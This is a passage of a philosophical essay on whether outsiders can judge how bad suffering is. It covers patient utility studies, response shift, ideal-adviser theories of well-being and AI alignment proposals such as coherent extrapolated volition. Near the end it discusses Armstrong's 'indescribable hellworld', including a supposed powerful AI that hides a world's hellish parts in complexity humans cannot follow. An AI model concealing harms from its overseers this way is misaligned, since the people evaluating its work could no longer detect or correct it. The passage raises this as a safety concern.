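If only experience can correct these mistakes, people who have had a condition and recovered should value it about as highly as people who still have it. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, tested this with colostomy, an operation after which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons can sometimes reverse it. The researchers surveyed 195 patients, of whom 100 had had the operation reversed, and 567 members of the public. Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, give the average time trade-off values:

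| Group | Value of life with a colostomy | Healthy years equal to ten years with one |
|---|---|---|
| Current patients | 0.84 | 8.4 |
| Former patients | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| Public | 0.63 | 6.3 |

The former patients had lived with a colostomy, but they valued it almost the same as people who had never had one. Smith and colleagues suggest that they did not remember their experience accurately and instead relied on a theory about how a colostomy must have affected their lives. If so, people who have had an experience may not still know how good or bad it was. A year after her week of pain, the judge might again have to guess how bad it was.

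But the former patients may have remembered accurately. *Happily Hopeless*, a later study by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed patients for six months after this operation or a similar one. It analyzed 71 patients, 30 with a permanent opening and 41 with one that surgeons could reverse. The patients rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Between the first week and the sixth month, the average rating rose from 5.57 to 6.89 among those with permanent openings and fell slightly, from 5.80 to 5.29, among those with temporary ones. Their ratings of life satisfaction diverged in the same way. Symptoms did not differ between the groups, so the researchers think that hope of recovery kept the patients with temporary openings from adapting.

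All the former patients in the 2006 study had had reversible colostomies. If many of them never adapted, they had a worse experience with a colostomy than the current patients, and their lower valuation may be correct. The later study is too small to settle this, since only 33 patients, 14 of them with temporary colostomies, gave ratings at both the start and the end. Surgeons also did not assign patients to the two groups at random.

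If this second explanation is right, the same physical condition can be better or worse to live with depending on what the patient expects. The judge would know that her pain would end after a week, whereas a prisoner under torture has no such assurance. Even if she felt the same sensation, she might not learn how bad it was for him, and she might learn more by asking him than by imitating his experience.

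Other studies find that patients give higher values, though not for every condition. Boyd (1990) asked five groups to value life with a colostomy. Jeong and Cairns report that rectal cancer patients who had one valued it at 0.915, while those whose treatment had not required one valued it at 0.804. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn’s disease* compared about 200 patients with 221 members of the public. For severe Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut, the patients' average was 0.73 and the public's was 0.65. For severe disease with fistulas, which are abnormal channels near the anus, the averages were 0.69 and 0.59. The groups hardly differed on the two milder states. If this pattern is general, outsiders are least reliable about the worst conditions, which matter most to the judge.

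But these outsiders are too pessimistic. An evaluator who made the same mistake about whole worlds would reject some acceptable ones but would not overlook a terrible one. The claim that outsiders underestimate suffering needs evidence that they are too optimistic.

There is some evidence that non-patients underestimate how bad pain is. Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005), in *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, expected non-patients to underestimate the severity of conditions that are subjective and have no clear outward sign, and found that pain patients gave pain *lower* values than non-patients did. This fits the torture experiments and suggests that outsiders are frightened by the visible parts of an illness and neglect what they cannot see. Another possibility is that people who get used to their pain stop seeing doctors about it, so a study of pain patients includes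 too many people who have not got used to theirs. Either way, healthy people seem to judge pain less accurately than colostomy, and their errors about pain are more likely to be in the direction that premise (4) requires.

Some of these gaps may also have little to do with experiences that words cannot convey. Wittenberg (2011) notes in *The effect of time of onset on community preferences for health states* that the descriptions researchers show to the public commonly leave out when the condition began, although patients value a condition differently once they have experience of it. Researchers could easily add "You have had this for six years" to a description. If adding this closed part of the gap, that part would have been due only to an incomplete description.

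### When the rating changes and the life does not

Patients and healthy people may also rate a health condition differently because they use the scale differently. In *It must be awful for them*, Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) point out that raters have to interpret the scale as well as judge the condition. They also consider reference points. People tend to notice small changes near their present state more than equal changes far from it, so a healthy person and a patient may see the same condition differently even if neither is mistaken.

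One person's ratings can also change over time through response shift, as the emigrant's might. In 1999, the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz published an influential account that divides response shift into three parts. In *recalibration*, a person's standards change, so the same number no longer means the same thing. In *reprioritisation*, the things she cares about change in importance. In *reconceptualisation*, she changes her mind about what she is rating, as when someone who thought of quality of life as physical fitness starts to include being useful to others.

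Suppose a woman with a chronic illness rates her life at 4 out of 10 in January and 7 in June, although nothing in her life has improved.

She may have recalibrated. On a fixed scale, her life might be at 40 both times she rates it, and the best life she can imagine at 100. In January, the worst life she can imagine is at 0, so her own is 40% of the way up and she rates it 4 out of 10. In the spring, she spends a month on a hospital ward and meets people who are much worse off than she had thought possible. The worst life she can imagine is now at −100, so her own is 140 points up a 200-point range and she rates it 7. She has learned something about other people's lives, but her values may not have changed.

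She may instead have reprioritised. Suppose that her health deserves a 3 in both months and her family life an 8. In January, health has a weight of 0.8 and family 0.2, so her rating is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4. By June the weights have reversed, and her rating is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 8 = 7. Her rating has risen because her priorities have changed, not because she has learned anything about how bad other lives can be.

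Researchers often look for response shift with a *then-test*. In June they ask the woman to rate her life in January again, by her present standards. If she now gives January a 7 instead of her original 4, they infer that her standards have shifted by 3 points. Since she also rates her present life a 7, they infer that her life has not changed.

The then-test would detect the shift here but not show which kind it was. She would give January a 7 whether she had recalibrated and was using her new scale or had reprioritised and was applying her new weights to the past. The difference matters for premise (2), which is about changes in values, not in the use of numbers.

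Researchers could distinguish reprioritising from recalibrating by asking her about trade-offs in both months. Before she reprioritised, she would have given up almost four points of family life for one more point of health. Afterwards, she would give up almost four points of health for one more point of family life. If she had only recalibrated, she would accept the same trades as before. But a change in her trades would not show that she had a new *terminal* value, since she might care more about her family only because she now needs them to look after her.

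This gives the time trade-off an advantage over simple ratings. A patient who says that ten years with a colostomy are worth 8.4 healthy years doesn't have to decide what "7 out of 10" means, so recalibration is less likely to explain the gap in the colostomy study. But her answer also depends on how much she values a longer life. Someone who has survived cancer may be reluctant to give up any years, whatever she thinks of her colostomy.

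The then-test also depends on memory. Suppose the woman's life, scale and priorities are the same in June as in January, and she rates her life at 4 both times. But she assumes she must have been miserable in January, soon after her diagnosis, so she re-rates that month at 2. Researchers would infer that her standards had become 2 points harsher and her life 2 points better, though neither had changed. Smith and colleagues suspect that former colostomy patients misjudge their past in a similar way.

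So even a large change in people's ratings after an illness does not show that the illness changed their terminal values. Some illnesses presumably do change them, but the then-test cannot show this.

### How far the evidence reaches

None of these studies involves extreme suffering. The torture experiments come closest in subject, but their participants felt only mild pain. Colostomy and severe Crohn's disease are serious conditions, but patients on average rate life with them as well worth living. Researchers cannot ethically produce worse suffering in an experiment, and people who are suffering terribly can rarely fill in a questionnaire.

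The judge, who has felt neither a toothache nor torture, could try to compare them in steps. Someone who has had both a toothache and a broken leg can say how many times worse the broken leg was. Someone else can compare a broken leg with a kidney stone, and so on up to torture. The judge could then multiply the answers, so no witness would have to compare torture with a toothache directly.

Small errors would compound, though. If there are ten comparisons and each is 10% too low, the final figure is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of what it should be. If the errors went in both directions, many would cancel out. But if people generally underestimate pains they are not feeling, and underestimate the worse of two pains more, most of the errors will go in the same direction. The torture experiments are a reason to worry about this, but they do not show how large the errors are.

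A figure about a third of what it should be could still be good enough. If the judge already rejects the world on the low estimate, correcting it would only make her more confident. The error matters if she accepts the world because of the low estimate. It also matters if some suffering is so bad that nothing could make up for it, because then no multiple of a toothache would express how bad it is.

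## A judge who has lived every option

A chain of witnesses whose pains range from toothache to torture is unreliable partly because each has felt only a few of those pains. Philosophers have long imagined a single witness who has experienced everything anyone might want to compare. If the judge knew what this witness would tell her about the world, she could take the advice and turn down the week of pain. Nobody will ever meet such a witness, but on some theories of value, the witness's preferences would still determine what is good for a person.

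### From Mill's judges to Railton's adviser

The idea goes back at least to John Stuart Mill. Jeremy Bentham had equated a person's good with pleasure, and Mill replaced this with a test that relies on *competent judges*. Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that, by this test, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that one does more for her well-being, whatever else is true of the two. Suppose a woman has spent years both gambling and gardening, and prefers gardening. By Mill's test she is better off gardening, even if she found gambling more exciting.

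Henry Sidgwick suggested that the good is what a person would desire if she had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what attaining it would be like. The judge's medical files give her only the intellectual part. A century later, Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. According to Loeb (1995), Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive the fullest possible criticism and correction by facts and logic. A man who wants to be a surgeon only because his father despised every other job might lose the desire after thinking hard about how surgeons and carpenters spend their days.

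These are early versions of the *full information account*, the theory that a person's good is what she would want for herself if fully informed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs how philosophers arrived at its best-known form:

1. On the simplest view, whatever a person desires is good for her. But she may want a strong drug only because she doesn't know its long-term effects.
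2. So her good must be what she would desire if she had full information. She would also need to know about the alternatives, understand what she had learned and reason well from it.
3. Even that may not be enough. To choose between two films, she has to know how each would affect her, and only someone who has seen them knows that.
4. But a person who had learned and experienced so much might want things that would be useless to her as she is. An uneducated labourer's fully informed self might love proving theorems, which has little to do with what would make the labourer's own life good.
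5. So her good is what her fully informed self would want her *actual* self to want.

Peter Railton took the last step in 1986. In his account, the fully informed self is an *ideal adviser*, who considers the labourer's situation and recommends something for a person in it. Sobel stresses that on theories of this kind, the right sort of desire, actual or hypothetical, makes a thing good for a person rather than merely tracking what is good for her.

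These theories concern what is good for a particular person, but the judge has to assess a whole world. She could use them in two ways. The inhabitants' advisers could determine how good each life is for the person living it, and she would then need to weigh the lives against each other. Or she could ask what her own adviser would want her to say about the world. Both uses require that someone can be fully informed about what torture is like and still be fit to give advice.

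### Hearing about lives and living them

David Sobel doubts that anyone can be a judge who has lived every option. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, and his argument depends on how the adviser gets her information.

The adviser might only read a complete description of each life she has to compare and then say which she would prefer. Sobel replies to this *report model* that one has to experience some lives to evaluate them. This is premise (1) applied to whole lives, and anyone who accepts it should agree that an adviser who has only read about torture is no better placed than the judge with her files. Sobel's reply would not have troubled David Lewis, who thought that knowing what an experience is like is an ability. His theory of value requires the idealised person to have perfectly accurate powers of imagination,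 rather than to know every true proposition. But to imagine a life perfectly, the adviser may have to picture it as someone who has never pictured any other, which is hard to do while remembering the thousands of lives she has already imagined.

The alternative is an *experiential model*, on which she lives each life herself. If she lives them one after another and remembers the earlier ones, they will affect how she experiences the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who had already had many kisses could not experience another the way a person would experience their first. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, adds that if each of the adviser's lives included 1963, the news of John F. Kennedy's assassination would have its real effect on her only the first time.

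The order of the lives can even reverse her ranking. Suppose that a woman could spend her life either in a fishing village or in a large city. Her adviser lives both lives and rates each out of 10 while living it:

| Order | Village | City | Preferred life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village first | 8 | 5 | Village |
| City first | 4 | 7 | City |

The adviser prefers whichever life she leads first. If she starts in the village, she knows nothing else and loves its routines, and she later finds the city frightening. If she starts in the city, she enjoys the crowds and later finds the village dull. Averaging her ratings over the two orders gives both lives a 6, although she never thinks they are equally good.

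Sobel thinks the most plausible way round this is an *amnesia model*. The adviser lives one life, loses her memory of it, lives the next and so on, and at the end recovers all her memories at once. Each life feels like her first while she lives it, so the others don't contaminate it, and in the example she therefore gives the village an 8 and the city a 7.

But she still has to compare the two at the end, and Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life can be very different from living it. The adviser who wakes with both sets of memories has a single outlook, which may not be close to either of her earlier ones. If she wakes with a taste for noise and novelty, she will remember being content in the village but not see why, and she may now rate it 4. If she wakes with a fisherman's habits, the city may drop to 5. Although amnesia stops one life from affecting how she experiences the next,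 her final outlook still affects how she judges them all.

The judge might also go mad. Suddenly remembering thousands of childhoods, bereavements and deaths, some of them under torture, might leave her unfit to advise anyone. A defender of the account could require her to be sane. But perhaps anyone who stayed sane through this would be so unlike the person she is advising that her preferences would have no bearing on what is good for that person.

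Even if the adviser stays sane, she may decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead, because she has known far better lives. People can react like this when they imagine living with severe brain damage, because they compare that life with the one they have now. The adviser may be judging an ordinary life in the same way, so her verdict might show only how far that life falls short of the better ones she has known. The same objection suggests that she could be too pessimistic about whole worlds. She might condemn a world without any torture because its happiest inhabitants seemed wretched to her.

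Sobel also asks which version of a person becomes the adviser. Campbell illustrates the problem with a woman named Susan, who could be idealised at 5, at 20 or at her present age of 50. We could instead idealise her at the end of her life, when she has the most experience, but her life could end in many ways, with a different self each time. These selves may disagree, and picking one seems arbitrary. J. David Velleman raised a related problem for Brandt. Nobody can know everything, so a person's psychology would have to change a great deal before he could, and different changes might leave him with different desires.

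### Ranking lives only by how they feel

Campbell defends the amnesia model by asking the adviser an easier question. The adviser now says which life was more satisfying to live, instead of which life she wants her actual self to have.

His adviser can enter any life as often as she likes, with no memory of anything outside it, and afterwards she remembers exactly how each moment felt. She compares every pair of lives. A life gets two points for each win and one for each comparison that is too close to call. Suppose she can't tell whether life X was more satisfying than life Y, or Y more than life Z, but is sure that X was more satisfying than Z. Then X has 1 + 2 = 3 points, Y has 1 + 1 = 2 and Z has 1 + 0 = 1. The scores rank all three lives, although two of the three comparisons were too close to call.

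This answers several of the objections. How satisfying a life was is a fact about that life, so any two advisers who lived it should agree. It therefore makes no difference whether we idealise Susan at 5 or at 50. If the adviser's present tastes mislead her about the village, she can go back and check. Loeb objects that advisers who repeated lives many times might become bored, bitter or indifferent. Campbell replies that with amnesia every repetition feels like the first.

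His adviser still needs an extraordinary memory. She is not in pain when she wakes, so unless she remembers torture at full strength, she will have an empathy gap of her own. If she does remember it that vividly, she may be no better able than the victim was to compare it with anything. Campbell admits that nobody could fully appreciate at once a sadist's pleasure in causing suffering and a philanthropist's pleasure in relieving it. He answers that people compare chocolate and strawberry ice cream even though nobody can taste both at once. But remembering chocolate does not stop anyone from attending to strawberry, while remembering torture at full strength might stop the adviser from attending to anything else.

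The easier question also has drawbacks. Campbell concedes that a person's most satisfying possible life might be that of a serial killer, and that her idealised self would probably not want it for her. His ranking is therefore not a ranking of what is good, unless only satisfaction matters. It also gives only the order of lives, not how far apart they are. The judge wanted to know how many good lives, if any, could make up for a life of torture, and learning that such a life ranks below every good life in the world would not tell her.

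### An adviser with the wrong character, or none

Rosati (1995) argues that even a fully informed adviser might have no authority over the person she advises. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, describes someone who freely tells his friends their faults. His adviser has to feel some empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and she may then want him to be kinder. But if he has no empathy himself, he may not care what she wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of him is obsessed with chocolate.

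Rosati assumes here *internalism* about a person's good, which differs from internalism about reasons. On this view, roughly, something can be good in itself for a person only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2011) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for this view and concludes that none succeeds. If Sarch is right, kindness might improve the tactless man's life even if he could never care about it. According to Shemmer, Rosati herself is unsure how much her objection shows. She allows that the adviser can have authority if the adviser's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us look for a better-informed one.

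The tactless man might also wish he were kinder, although his everyday desires don't reflect this. Rosati thinks full information accounts mishandle such ideals because they identify a person with the motivations she has now. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. The adviser could then appeal to the man's own ideal of kindness, if he has one.

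The judge is trying to get her verdict right, so she would not worry much if the adviser's concerns felt foreign. But she would still need to know where they came from. Suppose the adviser has been tortured and now cares about nothing except preventing torture. The judge can't tell whether the adviser understands more than she does or has only become a different kind of person. She has the same doubt about her own verdict after the week of pain, so consulting an imaginary self who has been through worse does not remove it.

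Shemmer adds that an adviser needs some standard for deciding what to want for someone else. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, that shows what would suit John. An adviser who wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her ordinary self might just be cruel. We could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the account was supposed to explain what that is.

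Rosati also argues that the adviser is impossible. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one doesn't change a person's tastes. But living a life of sympathetic attention to others, or a life of obtuseness, cultivates or stifles the sensibilities needed to appreciate that life. To appreciate both fully, the adviser would have to be so psychologically changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. A judge of worlds might have to appreciate the victim's terror, the torturer's enjoyment and the neighbors' indifference. If she could adopt all three outlooks equally well, it isn't clear what would make her side with the victim.

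Norlin thinks Rosati never proves the adviser impossible and can only point to our trouble imagining her. Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against the account as he states it. Campbell replies that the adviser does have a perspective, since all the lives are her experiences, and that she can compare them as we compare ours. This reply works best for his own question, which is about satisfaction. He grants that the demand for a settled standpoint has more force when the adviser's preferences determine what is valuable.

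### Asking less of the adviser

Most of these problems come from the demand that the adviser know *everything*. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that a person's good consists in getting what she actually desires, so he needs no adviser. But he suggests that people who do want one might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms by giving the adviser less information. Norlin similarly proposes that full information means all that the person is *capable* of knowing. The judge's adviser might then have felt a broken leg and a week of severe pain, but nothing that would have unhinged her.

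A weaker condition is easier to meet, but it has the odd consequence that some hidden badness disappears by definition. If the adviser's preferences determine what is good, then a horror she can't take in has no influence on what is good from the judge's standpoint. The victim's own adviser could still know about the horror, because the victim is evidently capable of experiencing it, so the torture would remain bad *for him*. But the judge's verdict on the world would no longer be mistaken because she had failed to appreciate how bad the torture was for him.

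Loeb raises a related problem with limiting the adviser's information. If the adviser could use only the science of her day, a person's good would depend on when that person lived. Smoking might have been good for a man in 1930 and bad for his grandson, although it damaged their lungs in the same way.

Another reply keeps full information and accepts that the advisers will sometimes disagree. A good theory of baldness should not sort every head into bald or not bald, and a good theory of well-being may leave some lives unranked. If the adviser who started in the village prefers the village and the one who started in the city prefers the city, perhaps neither life is better for the woman. The same could be true of the world the judge has to assess. If her possible advisers were evenly split on it, there would be no correct verdict, so none could be hidden from her. But someone being tortured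 in that world would find it hard to accept that there is no fact about whether his world is acceptable, only because the advisers who visited paradise last did not mind it.

A defender could also let the adviser make mistakes. Sobel's objections are damaging if the adviser's preferences have to be right every time, but ordinary people compare films, jobs and holidays well enough without perfect memories or unbiased tastes. An adviser who had lived most of the relevant lives and forgotten some details might still be far more reliable than anyone else. This is a good reply if we want to *find out* what is good, but someone who thinks the adviser's preferences *make* things good will find it harder to use, because he has to explain what she could be mistaken about.

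### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch turned this into a challenge to the whole approach in 2005. Someone who wants to know the time has reason to check that her watch has a good battery, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever her watch showed, she would have no reason to change the battery, since any reading would be correct. Similarly, it makes sense to inform the adviser if her preferences track an independent truth about value. If they create value, Enoch sees no reason to favor the adviser's preferences over the actual person's uninformed ones.

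Subjectivists have an obvious reason to rely on what people actually want, but people want poisons and disastrous marriages. Informed desires give better results, but Enoch suspects that subjectivists choose this idealisation *because* of the results, which would mean they already had some other standard of what is good. He makes an exception for those who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel points out that many of the theory's main defenders, including Railton and Brandt, intended to do this.

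Sobel's own answer, from his 2009 paper, begins with a test of which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful tester makes sure that the taster is equally hungry each time and cleans her palate between samples, and he varies the order. He takes these precautions so that she gets an accurate impression of what each flavour is like. He can do this without knowing which flavour she will prefer or thinking that one is best independently of her tastes.

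On this answer, the adviser needs information because uninformed desires are in a sense not for the thing itself. Sobel mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not realise that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, and would lose the desire if she knew what the marriage would really be like. The adviser learns facts about what things are like, so the subjectivist is not covertly relying on an independent standard of value. Sobel also doubts that anyone would choose this idealisation to rig the results, since it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

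His answer helps the judge describe how she might be mistaken. If she accepts the world of a few thousand torture victims, she may be accepting it as she pictures it, with pain as something people complain about and try to avoid. Before she feels anything, there could be a fact about whether she would accept that world if she pictured it accurately. A subjectivist who believes in hidden value facts has to find roughly this kind of fact.

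But the ice cream test is convincing because the taster's preferences between flavours stay the same. If pistachio permanently altered her sense of taste, she would not learn much about her favourite. Similarly, if an accurate impression of torture changes what the judge values for its own sake, her later verdict depends on her new values as well as the more accurate impression, and Sobel's rationale applies only to the impression. He also says that this rationale does not apply to an idealisation that cannot provide Sidgwick's perfect forecast. His answer to Enoch therefore makes his own 1994 objections more pressing, since they were reasons to doubt that anyone could have such a forecast. He still considers informed desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available, but admits that serious criticisms remain.

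### Extrapolating what people would want

Some AI researchers need an adviser because people who gave a very powerful AI a list of wishes might leave out something that matters. In 2004, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should instead act on what people would want if they were better informed. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out how people's wishes would develop ("extrapolated") and act where the results agree ("coherent").

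Yudkowsky illustrates the basic method with a person who is about to drink a glass of bleach because she thinks it is water. The AI first builds an accurate model of her decisions, which predicts that she will drink the bleach. The AI then separates her terminal values from her beliefs, replaces her beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and reruns the model, which now predicts that she would choose water.

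This works for bleach because what she learns about the glass doesn't change her terminal values. If premise (2) is true, pain is a harder case, because the AI would have to give the model an accurate idea of what torture is like without changing the values the AI is trying to consult. If part of that idea is a felt aversion, as Atiq thinks, there may be no clean way to do this.

Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson considered whether Sobel's objections apply to this proposal, and noted that its purpose differs from Railton's. Railton was giving an account of what a person's good is, which ought to be right in every case, whereas the AI only needs a method accurate enough to lead to a good outcome. An adviser who sometimes errs is therefore less of a problem for the AI.

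Muehlhauser and Williamson suggested a *parliament*, an idea adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of a person, starting at different points in her life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would vote on what to do and trade votes with each other. The parliament answers the complaint about too many voices by giving them a way to reach a decision. It also avoids the problems of restored memories, because no member has to live more than one life. But as with Pettigrew's weighting of selves, someone has to decide how much say each member gets. They mention that if most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, most members picked at random might be insane too.

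They also concede a gap that matters a great deal for the judge. If people have to experience some lives to evaluate them, no member of the parliament can compare her life with all the others, and members may misjudge how valuable parts of their own lives are. Muehlhauser and Williamson think this could be fatal to a theory of what value is, but that the members together might still know enough to bring about a good outcome.

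Suppose that 3 of the 100 members of the judge's parliament have been tortured. They vote to reject the world and lose 97 to 3. They could try to win by trading their votes on every other question for support on this one. But a member addicted to heroin could offer the same deal to secure a supply. Trading lets members who feel strongly win more often, whether or not they are right.

Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge that the parliament does less to answer the objection that the adviser might think her ordinary self better off dead. Yudkowsky has suggested a remedy, based on the fact that people typically mind a loss at least twice as much as they enjoy an equal gain. An adviser whose own life is worth 100 would see an ordinary life worth 60 as a loss of 40, which may feel as bad as a gain of 80 would feel good. Yudkowsky would have the AI convert such reactions into judgements of outcomes,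 so that the ordinary life counts as 60. The AI would also give the extrapolated self an accurate model of how the actual person experiences things, including how much she would enjoy improvements that the extrapolated self finds trivial.

Yudkowsky also rejects Sobel's assumption that the correct judgement of a life is the one a person would make after living it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he does not want an AI to treat this as a reason to give him heroin. He wants his *present* values to judge possible future experiences. Those values include some concern for satisfying his future desires, but the extrapolated self should not adopt those desires at full strength.

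To do this, the extrapolated self has to represent experiences accurately without being taken over by them. Yudkowsky admits he has no good idea how something could have values about conscious experiences without itself being conscious, and compares the task to modelling things getting wet without modelling any water. If an accurate model of torture had to contain something that suffers, the AI could not find out how bad the world was without creating more suffering.

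Even with that problem solved, the AI could not learn from the heroin example how much weight to give a torture survivor's conviction that nothing could make up for what he went through. Like the addict's enthusiasm, his conviction is an extremely strong motivation that the experience produced. Accepting every such motivation would lead the AI to give people heroin, but discounting them all might make it ignore its best evidence about torture. We can settle the heroin case with our present values because we already distrust an addict's craving. The judge has no settled view of the survivor's conviction, which is why she wanted the adviser to tell her whether to believe him.

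## Whether a world could be terrible in a way no one could explain

Suppose the AI gets past all these difficulties and works out that the world is terrible. It still has to tell the judge, who may be unable to follow the reasons. Stuart Armstrong's *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019) asks whether a world could be bad in a way that nobody could explain to us.

His example of a hellworld is one that contains a large number of simulated people under torture. It might look good at first glance, or even irresistibly good. He argues roughly as follows that some hellworlds are *indescribable*, which means that nobody could lay out their badness to us in full:

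1. The set of things that anyone can describe to us is finite.
2. The set of things that anyone can describe to us without fundamentally changing our values is smaller still.
3. So there are worlds that nobody can describe to us on those terms.
4. We have no reason to suspect that all of these worlds are good.

A powerful AI that wanted to build a hellworld could therefore make the hellish parts too complex for us to follow.

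Step (3) is less damaging than it sounds, because a description can leave out nearly everything about a world and still show that it is terrible. "Everyone is in agony" is true of infinitely many possible worlds, and a listener can tell that all of them are terrible without knowing their other details. Armstrong avoids this objection by supposing that the bad parts are themselves complex. But perhaps everything bad comes down to simple things like pain, fear and early death. The AI could then hide these among trillions of other facts, but anyone who found them could describe them in a sentence.

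Step (4) gives us no reason to think any of these worlds is terrible. Still, if there are very many of them, and how good a world is is unrelated to how hard it is to describe, it would be surprising if none were terrible.

Armstrong then imagines a powerful AI that we can trust, and that always speaks to us in a way that increases our understanding. He thinks it could do better than just telling us "it's an indescribable hellworld". Our values are changeable and not fully defined, so we need some procedure to establish what they are. It might pick out the values that stay constant, combine conflicting ones into a consistent whole, or extrapolate them, as Yudkowsky proposed. It only makes sense to say that a world is against our values if there is such a procedure, so the AI can tell us which value the world violates and which part of the procedure produced that value.

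For example, the AI might tell the judge that the world violates a value close to honesty, one she would reach by reconciling her hatred of lies with her fondness for surprise parties. She might never grasp how trillions of small deceptions combine to make the world terrible, but she would know roughly what was wrong with it. Armstrong thinks it would be hard to see how the world could be against our values at all if the AI could not indicate even approximately which value it violated, and he calls such a case "almost definitionally impossible".

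So he thinks there could be indescribable hellworlds but probably no un-summarisable ones. He concludes that a trustworthy AI acting as devil's advocate could keep us out of hellworlds, but he is very sceptical that anyone can build one. He thinks anyone who did would probably have solved the problem of making AI safe.

### A ten-year lecture and a silent agony

A reader of Armstrong's post asked what evidence he had for step (2), especially for his claim that the second set is *much* smaller than the first. Armstrong answered by asking whether anyone could imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without their values changing. Another reader replied that the lecture would mainly affect instrumental values.

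Suppose a woman hears ten years of lectures on fish farming and stops eating fish. That alone doesn't show that she has a new terminal value, and even if she does, her values might have changed over ten years without the lectures.

Armstrong responded that in many areas people have no terminal values until somebody presents them with a problem. They then form one, often in a way that depends on how the problem was phrased, and stick to it. If he is right, the lectures may give the woman a value about fish where she had none, rather than replace one she already held. The case would then fit premise (2) less well than it first appears to. Her earlier values didn't imply that a world full of fish farms was good or bad, so the lecturer did not reveal that it was terrible by those values. A second lecturer with a different emphasis might have left her with the opposite view, and neither would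 have corrected a mistake.

In a further exchange, one reader imagined a world containing pain infinitely worse than anything anyone on Earth has felt. The only sufferers are those who cannot tell others about it: animals, young children, the dying, and people whom the pain leaves unable to speak or to remember it. From outside, this world would look almost exactly like ours, and we might even be living in it. Armstrong agreed that we might be, but pointed out that the reader had been able to describe it to him.

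His answer seems right, because our problem in this case is a lack of evidence. An honest AI that had found the pain could tell us that dying people are in agony, and we would understand, though we might have to take its word for it. But we would understand only as the judge understands her medical files. If the pain really were infinitely worse than any we have known, we would learn from the word "agony" that it was extreme pain, and we could still badly underestimate it.

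### Where the summary runs out

Armstrong defines a hellworld by *our* values, and his counter-argument depends on this. If value is independent of evaluators, a world could be terrible because of something that no procedure applied to our values would pick out. The AI might know the world was terrible but have nothing it could point us to. It could make up a name for the property that makes the world bad, but we would learn nothing from hearing it.

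Armstrong could correctly say that such a world isn't a hellworld in his sense. But someone who believes in evaluator-independent value will still want to know whether the world is terrible, and Armstrong's argument doesn't rule out that it is.

His argument also has trouble when value does come from us. The procedure that establishes the judge's values might include her week of pain, on the grounds that she cannot know what she thinks of torture before she has felt any. Suppose the week would give her a new terminal value, by which the world is terrible. The AI runs the procedure and truthfully reports that she would object to the world after that week. It can also tell her that the pain is the step that leads to the objection.

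She would learn only a little from this report. A week on heroin would also give her new objections, so she needs a reason to include the pain in the procedure but exclude the heroin. If she already has one, the report is like testimony from someone whose judgement she trusts more than her own. Otherwise, she has no reason to regard the new value as hers, and the AI has told her only how a certain experience would change her.

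How much the AI can add depends on the value. Pain is a relatively easy case because the judge has heard of it and knows that people hate it, so the AI can tell her roughly what the new value is about. If the procedure led to a value unlike any she has now, the AI might have to say that her later self would object for a reason she could not yet follow. This would be the trivial kind of summary that Armstrong wanted to improve on.

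He adds that if there is no single correct way of formalising our values, the AI could list the plausible ones and identify those under which the world is a hellworld. But if the procedure involved 20 choices with two defensible options each, there would be 2²⁰, or about a million, versions of our values to list. The AI could report that the world is a hellworld under 30% of them, but the judge would still have to decide whether the versions that include a week of pain deserve more weight than the others.

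### Whether doubt limits how bad a world can be

Charlie Steiner, who also writes about AI safety, does not believe in indescribable hellworlds. He describes them as worlds that are bad even though they seem fine at first, on closer inspection, after careful thought, and when we build tools to help us examine them. He thinks anyone who finds this plausible is treating goodness as something beyond anything human judgement could ever respond to.

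He accepts that there is no single standard for what counts as an explanation, so a world might seem bad by one standard and fine by another. This could look a bit like indescribable badness. But he thinks our doubt about whether such a world is bad limits how hellish it can be. He compares this to the idea that hard choices matter less, and adds that a preference that cannot influence what he chooses must be weak.

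The comparison works for some hard choices. Someone who knows two flats well and still can't decide between them will probably be about equally happy in either. But someone with two unlabelled bottles, one of which contains poison, also has a hard choice, and it matters enormously which one she drinks. Her doubt comes from not knowing which bottle contains the poison, and she could have the same doubt however bad the poison was.

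If the judge's doubt about the world is like the doubt about the flats, Steiner is right. The judge would have taken everything in, and her values would be almost evenly balanced, so if value comes from her attitudes, the world could not be very bad. But she has never felt pain, so her doubt may be more like the doubt about the bottles. Her preference that nobody should suffer unbearably isn't weak, and it would decide the matter at once if she realised how much of that suffering the world contained.

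One objection to Steiner is similar, that doubting an inconvenient model does not entitle us to ignore it. Reasons to think that a world is bad still count when we are unsure of them. Suppose the judge thinks the world is equally likely to be worth 10 or −1,000. Its expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −495. Her doubt does not change how bad the world actually is, and although it roughly halves the expected badness, she still has plenty of reason to reject the world.

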